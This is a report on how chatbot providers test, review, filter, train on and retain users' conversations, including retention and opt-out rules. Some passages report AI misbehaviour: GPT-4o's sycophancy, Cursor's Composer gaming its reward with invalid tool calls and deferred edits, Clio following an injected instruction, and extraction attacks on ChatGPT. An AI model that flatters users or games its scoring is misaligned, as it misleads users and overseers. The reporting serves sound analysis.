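The GPT-4o episode is strong evidence that users can prefer a version of a chatbot that serves them worse. The A/B test made this harder to notice because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to help train the update. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, which will raise the update's score in the test. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery would not improve.

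The timing of the measurement matters too. Suppose the tenant is wrong about the deposit because the lease allows the landlord to keep part of it for unpaid rent. A sycophantic chatbot calls the landlord a thief and writes a furious letter. The tenant gives it a thumbs up that evening and loses the dispute two months later. A better chatbot points out the clause in the lease and gets a thumbs down. An A/B test that ends after a week would favour the first chatbot.

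Researchers can ask users directly about longer-term effects. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared automated labels of people's chats with their survey answers. The survey asked, for example, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset to lose access to it. Someone who depends on a chatbot may answer yes to both and also rate every one of the chatbot's responses highly. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, but had not yet made that research part of its launch process.

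Return visits are not a good substitute for such surveys, because people come back both to chatbots they find useful and to chatbots they feel unable to do without. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as return visits can be much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts are.

Satisfaction is better evidence when the user can check the answer immediately. The tenant knows that the deposit was £1,200, and a programmer can see whether the code runs. Even in April 2025, user feedback helped OpenAI discover the problem within days of the launch. The A/B test had included few people and only the metrics OpenAI had thought to track.

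### What users are told, and whether to test at all

OpenAI says it tests new versions on a small number of users but doesn't mention asking for their agreement. Only the planned alpha phase is opt-in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains how to opt out of training but doesn't mention A/B tests. Users who have turned off training therefore can't conclude from that page that they are excluded from the tests.

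Business customers get a clearer choice. An organisation that uses the API can choose to share data, which OpenAI may use to "measure model quality", according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Only an owner can turn on sharing, and accounts with zero data retention cannot take part. If an owner allows feedback in the Playground, OpenAI's test page for developers, a member who clicks thumbs down can send the whole conversation up to that point, including any files.

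Harvard's institutional review board, which checks whether research treats its subjects ethically, approved the study of ChatGPT use. In the United States, companies usually don't need such approval to test their own products, because the federal rules on research with people mainly cover government-funded studies.

The best argument for A/B tests is that the alternative is often worse. A provider that does not test an update on 1% of its users will probably release it to everyone at once, also without their consent and with no comparison group to reveal any harm. Random assignment also separates the effect of the update from everything else that changes in the same week, such as the start of the school year. Providers can use A/B tests to look for harm, too. If OpenAI's A/B test had measured how often each version of GPT-4o endorsed a bad decision, the company might have stopped the launch.

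Critics can reply that testing a chatbot is different from testing a new button on a web page, because people ask chatbots about suicidal thoughts, illnesses and marriages, and a change in a chatbot's personality may affect what they do. The company also decides what counts as success in a test, and it has a commercial interest in return visits. Users do not know which version they have, so someone who gets unusually bad advice has no reason to suspect an experiment. The argument that everyone would otherwise get the update also fails for versions the company would never have released without a good test result.

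Asking for volunteers would solve the problem of consent but weaken the evidence. People who sign up for early versions are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than the average user, and may be quicker to notice flattery or less likely to act on it. A provider could instead tell all users that it runs tests and let them opt out. It would probably lose fewer participants, and those who remained would be more typical of its users.

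Neither approach settles whether to include people in distress in tests of a chatbot's personality. A provider could exclude them to avoid exposing them to an unproven version, but it would then have no evidence of how the new version affects them until after its release to everyone.

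## Turning conversations into training data

A large chatbot service produces far more conversations than its provider can use for fine-tuning. Some are off limits because of the account type or the user's settings, and the provider chooses among the rest. A chat that went badly can be more useful than one that went well, because it gives developers a mistake to correct.

### How a provider selects chats

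Meta published an unusually full account of this selection in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company improved the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After finishing each version of the model, Meta collected conversations with it and used some of them to train the next. It made 15 versions this way and released the last eight to the public.

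Software first filters the conversations for privacy and safety. It then converts the remaining text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio also uses to compare meanings, and drops prompts that are very similar in meaning to others. If 5,000 tenants have asked for a letter about a deposit, the model will learn little from the last 4,900 requests.

Next, Meta adjusts the makeup of the sample. At least 10% must come from the first exchange of a conversation, and no character can account for more than 3%. The company also balances languages, regions, lengths and purposes, and keeps prompts of varying difficulty. It estimates difficulty using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A prompt that repeatedly gets low-scoring answers is probably hard.

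People then read each selected chat, along with the character's description and one or more possible responses. They may answer questions about a response, rank two responses or rewrite a bad one. The questions changed over time, but Meta always asked whether the chatbot had refused a harmless request and whether it was repeating a stock phrase. Software screens the ranked pairs for large differences in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to prefer long responses.

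Meta wanted people to chat more, so its choices may not suit a company that sells a general assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published their selection rules in as much detail.

### Five uses for one chat

Take the invented tenant who asked for a short letter about a £1,200 deposit, got a full page with the wrong amount, and thanked the chatbot for a corrected version. A provider could use this chat in at least five ways:

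| Use | What the provider takes from the chat | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Example to imitate | The first request, paired with a short letter giving £1,200 | Trains the chatbot to write that letter |
| Comparison | The request and both letters, with the second marked as better | Trains the chatbot or a reward model to prefer the second |
| Reward signal | The second letter and the tenant's thanks | Trains a reward model to predict which answers users will like |
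| Test case | The request and a checklist: correct amount, under 150 words | Checks each new version of the chatbot |
| Pattern for synthetic prompts | A description: "user states an amount and wants a short formal letter" | Has a language model invent similar requests, about gym fees or hire cars |

When the chat serves as an example to imitate, software adjusts the model's weights to make each successive token of the good letter more likely. The letter can come from the original conversation, from an annotator, or from rejection sampling, in which a model generates several new answers to the tenant's request and a reward model picks the best. The tenant's words can therefore enter training even if the chatbot's original replies do not. Meta rebuilds its rejection-sampling data from recent conversations for every new version.

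For comparisons, Nie and colleagues use a reward model that gives each answer a number, r. The estimated probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ again converts a number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the short letter scores 2.0 and the long one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the short letter an 82% chance of winning. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose the short letter and 1.70 if they chose the long one, so surprising choices change the weights more.

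Users' reactions can serve as a reward signal without annotators. Han and colleagues built a reward model for Meta's chatbot from a million answers, each labelled by whether the user had added a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the training examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But the model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since few users like being refused. Filtering the data hardly helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety score to offset the bias.

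A test case works only if the provider keeps it out of training. Otherwise, a new version might pass because it has memorised the letter.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. The article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on them. The documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

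The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors read a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Other outlets then retold the report, often with details from the part behind 404 Media's paywall. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes some of the reviewers' instructions, which allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Reviewers also look for condescension, emojis and answers that miss the question. They flag only obvious factual errors, and they work separately from the teams that review threats and self-harm. One reviewer earned more than $50 an hour and complained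 that the rules kept changing and often conflicted.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. This is probably the most important detail for privacy, because the summary might identify someone whose prompt reveals little about them. For example, it might show that the writer of a letter about a deposit is a midwife with twins in a particular town. These accounts all rely on 404 Media's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

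Some later coverage goes beyond the evidence. A picture caption in Tech Times UK describes the project as exposing millions of users to privacy risks, but the article does not give the number of conversations contractors have read.

In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them. Constantin argues that, under this ruling, hiding usernames does not excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors. The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI had told them enough. When 404 Media asked where it had told users, the company did not answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page. Its privacy policy mentions access by "service providers", but few people would take that to mean that a stranger might read their conversations about private matters such as divorce.

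Meta faced similar reports a year before OpenAI did. In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Shibu (2025) relayed the accounts of people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. Several said they had seen phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but allows access to some of it for personalisation projects.

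### How reliable are the ratings?

A follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), cites another internal document showing that OpenAI's contractor projects can include more than ten thousand people. This figure also covers work outside Project Lily, so it is not the number of people reading users' chats.

Contractors are not allowed to use AI for the work, and reviewers check that they don't. The reviewers look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, and are not allowed to use AI detection software because it is unreliable. Several people have lost their jobs as a result of these checks. A contractor who has worked for various AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

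A rater who deliberately picks the worse of two answers is wrong every time, twice as often as one who picks at random. If 4% of ratings were random and 1% were deliberately wrong, about 3% of all comparisons would be wrong. A provider can limit the effect of bad raters by having several people rate each chat and using the majority choice, but then more people read the chat.

### How software removes personal details

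OpenAI has published a version of the filter it uses, so outsiders can test it. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists the eight categories of information the filter looks for: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For every token, a small language model estimates the probability of 33 labels. One means "not private", and the rest are four labels for each category, which mark the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item of a single token. Software then chooses the most likely valid sequence of labels. For example, the end of an address cannot directly follow the beginning of a name.

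Suppose the tenant writes, "Joan Adomite has kept my £1,200 deposit for 14 Mill Lane." If the filter works, it replaces the name and the address with placeholders. It leaves in the amount and the details of the dispute because the annotator needs them to judge the letter.

On a standard collection of artificial text, the filter found 98% of the private tokens. It did much worse on short English examples that de Bourcy and colleagues generated with GPT models to test how far it depends on clues, such as the words "my home number is":

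| Type of information | Share found with no clue | Share found with a clue before it | Share found with a clue after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| Addresses | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| All eight categories | 58% | 86% | 71% |

Elsewhere, the model card gives the overall figure for English text with a clue before the information as 96% rather than 86%, apparently for the same 1,181 examples, and does not explain the difference. Either way, the results are a reason to worry about chats, where people often type fragments and might answer a question with just "14 Mill Lane".

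Small error rates also add up. If a conversation contains ten identifying details and the filter has a 98% chance of catching each one, it has about an 82% chance of catching all ten, assuming the errors are independent. If its chance of catching each detail is 86%, its chance of catching all ten drops to about 22%.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the published version of OpenAI's filter on 32 collections of text. In English customer-support messages, it scored 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. Names and postal addresses vary more between cultures than email addresses do. A half-masked address counted as a failure. In artificial medical and legal questions, the filter missed nearly a fifth of the private details, in line with OpenAI's own result of about 20%.

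The evidence on other alphabets is mixed. Uppala's scores for names were 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, compared with an average of 0.21 for seven languages written in the Latin alphabet. The low scores in all these languages suggest that the text, taken from a general test of recognising names, was unlike the filter's training data. In OpenAI's test on artificial text full of private details, the filter found 86% of the details in Arabic and 89% in Russian. Chats are probably more like OpenAI's text, but neither test used real chats.

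OpenAI fine-tunes the filter for its own use, so the internal version may do better. But it warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss details in short texts.

### Names that do not look like names

A larger language model does not necessarily solve the problem. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They put each name into five short texts that would make sense with either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. They then asked 12 language models to find the personal details.

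GPT-5 found 97% of common American first names but only 72% of unusual names, and just 12% of the unusual names that resembled minerals. GPT-5 mini found over 99% of the common names and 86% of the unusual ones. Newer models generally found more names than older ones.

The texts were deliberately ambiguous, so these figures do not show how often a filter misses names in everyday chats. People also struggled with the names that the models often got wrong, and volunteers in a survey recognised only about two-thirds of them as names of people. But the models miss some names more often than others, so a tenant called Williams is better protected than one called Adomite.

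Pham and colleagues also tested the part of Clio that summarises single conversations. When the simulated user asked for a paraphrase, 3.9% of the summaries leaked the unusual name. When the user added an instruction to keep the name intact, the share rose to 18.2%, because Clio's model sometimes followed an instruction meant for the chatbot. Common names leaked in 7.6% of summaries with or without the instruction, mostly because some, such as Austin, are also place names. Clio's later steps would remove some of these leaks, but a training pipeline that passes single chats to annotators lacks the protection of grouping chats into clusters.

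Even a perfect filter would leave the rest of the story in place, because none of OpenAI's eight categories covers an illness, a job or a quarrel at a parish meeting.

### Can a model repeat a chat?

Training makes a model more likely to produce each successive token of an example, so a model that has processed the same text many times may reproduce it word for word. If the tenant's letter is among the examples, a user who types its opening words might get the rest, including the address if the filter missed it.

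*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages that had appeared in only one training document. Repetition makes such copying far more likely. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Dropping near-identical chats therefore protects privacy as well as saving work.

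Commercial chatbots have leaked training text too. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, and they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

Those studies mainly concern the text that models are trained on first, while providers usually add chats later, during fine-tuning. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* that openly available models also readily reproduced data from this later stage. Counting only near-exact copies would have understated the amount at least tenfold, because many outputs had the same content with small changes in wording. This is the most relevant evidence for chats, but it shows that an attacker can recover many examples, not that they can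 find a particular one.

No one appears to have published the rate at which a current commercial model memorises individual chats. If, say, a provider selects one chat in 1,000 for training and the model memorises one in 100 of those, any given chat has a one in 100,000 chance of being memorised, and somebody would still have to find a prompt that brings it out. At the same one-in-100 rate, a model trained on a million chats would memorise 10,000 of them. A contractor is much more likely to read the tenant's letter than a chatbot is to recite it.

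### Why one chat is hard to remove

A provider can find and delete a chat in a database, but nobody can subtract that chat's contribution from a model already trained on it. Each batch of examples slightly changes a very large number of weights, and every later change starts from the altered weights.

The only certain way to remove a chat's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end processors for one to two days for one round of Meta's training on heart reactions, which was only a late stage of making the model. No company will retrain a model for every deletion request. It can leave the chat out of the data for its next model, but the current one will keep whatever it has learned until the company retires it.

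Researchers have tried methods that take less computation, known as unlearning, which train a model to stop producing certain text, but the model may still retain the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Afterward, the models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them reversed much of its effect.

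A provider can also block a specific phone number or address from appearing in answers. This protects the person in practice, but the provider has to keep a record of the detail to block it.

### Training on live feedback

Most of the methods above take weeks or months, but some companies now train on users' reactions within hours. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained a model called Tab on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

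Together, these two changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. The benefit is that users would ignore about 487 suggestions instead of 700.

Cursor does the same with Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Software collects billions of tokens from sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. The new version goes to users if it passes a set of tests. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor does not give the size of the test or the margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable these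 small changes are.

Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. Later, it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. Programmers soon find out whether code works, which helps expose such tricks. Flattery is harder to catch, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training.

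Meta moves more slowly and relies less on raw reactions. Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they used annotators' rankings instead. They tested five signals but used only two to select training examples: how likely the user was to reply within ten minutes and how likely they were to give a thumbs up. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight public versions increased both the breadth and depth of people's engagement with the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The share of instructions the characters followed also rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, which is better evidence of improvement than higher engagement.

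A model may not need much feedback to change. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an AI agent's score on a set of test tasks rose from 21.3 to 34.6 after 500 pieces of feedback and reached 41.2 by the end of the experiment. With so little feedback, one person's reaction counts for far more than it does among Cursor's billions of tokens.

Fast training also gives users less time to delete a chat before it is used for training. With a new model version every five hours, a user who deletes a chat the next day may do so four versions after it was used.

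## What deletion, opt-outs and private modes change

A user who objects to this processing has three main options: turn off training in the settings, use a private mode, or delete the chat. Turning off training leaves the chat in storage. A private mode shortens how long the chat is stored but does not stop the safety checks. Deletion removes the text, with exceptions, but cannot reverse what software or people have already done with it.

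### The rules at five companies

The table covers personal accounts, since business contracts set their own retention periods. The rules for ChatGPT come mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and those for Claude mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The rules for Gemini and Copilot come mainly from Google's and Microsoft's privacy pages. The entry on human review at Microsoft relies on DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services. The Meta column is older because it uses the policies that King and colleagues examined in May 2025. "Not stated" means the answer is not in these documents, though the company may give one elsewhere.

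| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | November–December 2026 | Undated; privacy policy updated July 2026 | October 2026 | January–August 2026 | May 2025 |
| Is training on by default? | Yes | Yes, though new users see the choice at sign-up | Yes, with "Keep activity" on | Yes | Yes |
| Can the user opt out? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by turning off "Keep activity" | Yes | No clear route |
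| Storage of an ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it; if training is on, de-identified data for up to 5 years | 18 months, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user chooses | 18 months | As long as Meta needs it |
| Storage after deletion | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | Not stated | Not stated |
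| Private mode | No training; storage for up to 30 days | Not used to improve Claude; storage period not stated | No training; storage for 72 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can people read chats? | Yes, for safety, support and legal matters, and for training unless the user opts out | Yes, for safety, and for training if the user allows it | Yes, for safety and to improve services | Yes, for safety and quality | Not stated, but contractors have described doing so |
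| Storage of flagged chats | Longer if security requires it; no limit stated | Text for up to 2 years, classification scores for up to 7 | Up to 3 years if reviewed; longer if security requires it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Storage of chats the user has rated | Not stated | 5 years | Up to 3 years | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat past the 30-day limit if it must do so for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. If OpenAI has already put a copy of the tenant's letter into a training set without the tenant's name, deleting the chat may not remove the copy.

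Anthropic's five-year period raises a similar question. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but does not state on its retention page whether it also erases a de-identified copy already in its training pipeline. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) interprets the rules to mean that deletion overrides the five years. That is reasonable, but Anthropic could also keep its promise by storing the copy without using it.

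Deleting a ChatGPT conversation can also leave its attachments behind, because ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately, in sections called Library and Space, where the user has to delete them. The tenant could delete the letter and still have the photo of the lease in storage. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company can train on it.

In December 2025, Microsoft told Copilot users that it did not train its models on the files they uploaded, whatever their settings. By August 2026, it was treating a file "just like any other conversation", so the user's training setting applied to files too. Someone who had relied on the earlier promise and left training on would now need to turn it off to keep their files out of training.

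Some products also have more than one training setting. OpenAI has separate controls for voice chats and for the wider programming environment in Codex, and turning off training in ChatGPT does not change the Codex setting. Google does not use recordings from Gemini Live, its voice feature, to improve its services unless the user allows it. Transcripts of the same conversations fall under the "Keep activity" setting, so Google can train on them by default.

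### What each choice leaves running

The next table shows how deletion, opt-outs and private modes affect each use of a conversation. It combines the rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and names a company where its rule differs or where it is the only one that states a rule.

| Use | Opting out of training | Private mode | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety screening | Continues | Continues | Does not undo it; flagged text and scores may remain |
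| Titles | No change at OpenAI, where chats stay in the history | Chat stays out of the history; whether software still writes a title is not stated | Title leaves the history with the chat |
| Bulk analysis | Google may still create anonymised data; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Quality scoring | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for scores; chats the user has rated may remain |
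| Training | Stops for new chats, with exceptions | Does not train the chatbot | Stops future use, with exceptions; existing models do not change |
| Human review | Stops for training; continues for safety | Continues for safety at Google | Google keeps reviewed chats for up to 3 years |

The companies' studies provide some of the details for the row on bulk analysis. OpenAI excluded users who had opted out of training from its study of how people use ChatGPT. Anthropic did not mention a similar exclusion for the Claude.ai chats in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Google, the most explicit of the three, tells users that their Gemini settings do not control the processing of chats to create anonymised data.

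Companies document quality scoring the least. Google lists "measure performance" among its purposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic refer to improving their services. Using a model to score chats could fall under any of these phrases. A user who has turned off training therefore cannot tell whether software still scores their conversations, or how long the company keeps the scores.

Opting out of training removes more features in some products than in others. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their full history. In Gemini, "Keep activity" controls both training and history, so users who turn it off can't return to chats they start afterward, and they lose connections to apps such as Google Workspace. Christakis objects that this pushes people who need their old chats into accepting training. As a workaround, Gemini users can leave the setting on and use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, but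 they have to remember to open one before typing.

ChatGPT's temporary chats remain partly tied to the user's account. If the user leaves personalisation on, ChatGPT can use existing memories in a temporary chat, but it does not create new ones. If the user saves the chat, the account's usual training setting then applies to it, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

### Exceptions to the opt-out

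Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team even after a user has turned off training, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* The tenant's angry message could therefore help train a classifier to recognise threats, even though Anthropic would not use it to teach Claude to write letters. This exception is useful to the company because, without real examples, its classifiers would learn mostly from invented ones, and people who try to evade them could opt out of contributing. But a user whose harmless chat is flagged by mistake also loses part of the opt-out, probably without knowing it.

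OpenAI has a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which give approved users more help with sensitive work. During sessions in the Daybreak programme, OpenAI may train on a personal account's conversations even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The user's setting still applies outside those sessions.

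A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also override an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has turned off training rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, if the tenant spends an hour describing the dispute, a divorce and a debt, then clicks thumbs down because ChatGPT misspelled the landlord's name, OpenAI may train on all of it.

When a user sends feedback with "Keep activity" off, Google collects context that can go beyond the rated conversation to include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps. Trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its models.

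When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train on it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, lists feedback and safety flags as the two exceptions to an opt-out.

Christakis counts two companies that let feedback override an opt-out: OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Google's and Anthropic's rules have much the same effect, so the count is closer to four of the five services he compares. He recommends that companies either end the practice or show a clear notice before the click takes effect. A notice would take little effort to add, and users could still send examples of bad answers.

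Companies also differ on whether an opt-out covers older chats:

| Company | What opting out covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | New conversations |
| Google | Future chats |
| Anthropic | New and stored chats, except in training that has already started |
| Microsoft | Past, present and future data |

The OpenAI and Google entries leave the status of earlier chats unclear, so deleting them as well is safer for a user who wants to keep them out of training. Anthropic's rule comes from *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, and Microsoft's from a statement in Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024). Even under Microsoft's broad wording, opting out cannot change a model already trained on the data.

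### A flagged chat and an unflagged one

Suppose a tenant with a personal Claude account turned off training long ago and has two chats on 1 December 2026. One asks for a polite letter about the deposit. The other begins "I could kill my landlord", and a classifier wrongly flags it as breaking the rules. The tenant deletes both on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic keeps everything for the longest period it normally allows, and counts flagged material from the day of the flag, the two chats have very different futures:

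| Date | Unflagged chat | Flagged chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Anthropic stores the text | Anthropic stores the text and the classification score, and a reviewer may read the chat |
| 1 January 2027 | Leaves the tenant's history | Leaves the tenant's history |
| 31 January 2027 | Anthropic has deleted the text | Anthropic still has the text |
| 1 December 2028 | No text left | Anthropic deletes the text but keeps the score |
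| 1 December 2033 | No text left | Anthropic deletes the score |

Anthropic's retention page does not mention how long the company keeps scores for chats that were never flagged.

An automated flag is enough to start the longer storage periods, without a reviewer's decision. Anthropic does not say whether it shortens them when a reviewer dismisses the flag. Classifiers that look for rare harms produce mostly false flags, so much of the text stored for two years may well be harmless.

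For the last five years in this example, Anthropic would hold a score without the text that produced it. Christakis points out that old scores help a company see whether a classifier is triggering more or less often over time. Anthropic could do that with scores separated from people's accounts, but it does not say on its page whether it separates them. If a score stays linked to an account after 2028, nobody could reread the message to check whether the flag was a mistake.

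If the tenant had allowed training, a de-identified copy of the polite letter could have entered Anthropic's training pipeline during December, where it could normally stay for up to five years. If the tenant had clicked thumbs up, Anthropic could have kept the whole conversation until December 2031.

OpenAI would delete the unflagged ChatGPT chat on the same schedule, but it gives no maximum period for text it keeps for security reasons. On Gemini, retention would depend more on human review than on the flag. If a reviewer had read either chat, Google could keep a copy for up to three years, separated from the tenant's account. The separation gives the tenant some privacy, but it also means that deleting the chat does not delete the copy.

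### Two comparisons of the policies

King and colleagues' study of six American developers shows how hard these rules are to find. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened new accounts and collected the documents shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They then labelled passages by hand rather than with language models, which they considered unreliable. They based their categories mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

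The researchers needed six documents for OpenAI alone. In nearly every case, they found practices in the secondary documents that the company had left out of its main policy. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, and Microsoft excluded their data from training.

The evidence that all six companies train on chats by default is weaker for Amazon than for the rest. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The study is also inconsistent about Google. The table lists a way to opt out, but according to the text, Google offers no clear way to do so. Neither problem affects the finding that the other five companies train on chats by default. More recent documents show that four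 of them still did, and Meta's entry has no later source.

Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. He collected policies, help pages and screenshots between 1 and 23 February 2026. Where the documents were unclear, he recorded the gap as a finding. DeepSeek had the most gaps. Its policy mentioned a right to opt out of training, but he could not find a clear description of how to use it.

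All five companies allowed human reviewers to read some chats. Christakis praises Google as the only one that plainly warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. He says the warning is in the interface, but the text he quotes comes from Google's privacy page, which many Gemini users will never open.

Both studies are good evidence of what a team of researchers could learn by reading the documents carefully, but neither tested what the companies do with the data. If a company kept deleted chats for 60 days instead of the stated 30, both methods would miss it.

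Christakis also proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. A provider would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, would delete them on a strict schedule, and would use encryption to limit what its own staff could read. Existing private modes offer some of these protections, but users mostly have to trust the company to keep its promise. People in danger also talk about their health, so a provider would still have to decide when a reviewer could open a sealed chat. Christakis would allow some human review but wants to minimise it, and leaves the exact design open.

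### What users believe

According to Christakis, no large, representative survey has asked people what they think happens to their chats. The surveys he cites mostly measure something slightly different, such as what people want companies to do. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. Many who gave these answers may already know that companies do otherwise.

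In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers the same year, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical questions with a chatbot. Respondents also named privacy and security as the main condition for trusting the technology. Someone can care about privacy and still ask a chatbot a medical question, for example because a doctor's appointment is expensive and the chatbot is free.

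The most direct evidence is a study of British users in which 76% lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis credits this figure to two different papers in separate footnotes, so it warrants some caution. The study also measured general understanding, so someone could score badly and still know that companies train on chats.

People who ask the chatbot itself may not get a dependable answer, since chatbots can be wrong about their own companies' rules. Christakis asked all five whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. Each answer began by describing the risk as very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as turning off training, using placeholders or keeping the best ideas out of the chat. A user who read only the first sentence would be more confident than the rest of the answer justified. The test was small, with one question put once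 to each product.

### European rights

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, and the ground affects what the user can do about it. Google's ground for answering questions in Gemini is its contract with the user. Its ground for improving its models and detecting abuse is "legitimate interests", which requires Google to weigh its reasons against the user's rights. It asks for consent for a few features, including Memory and the use of voice recordings to improve its services.

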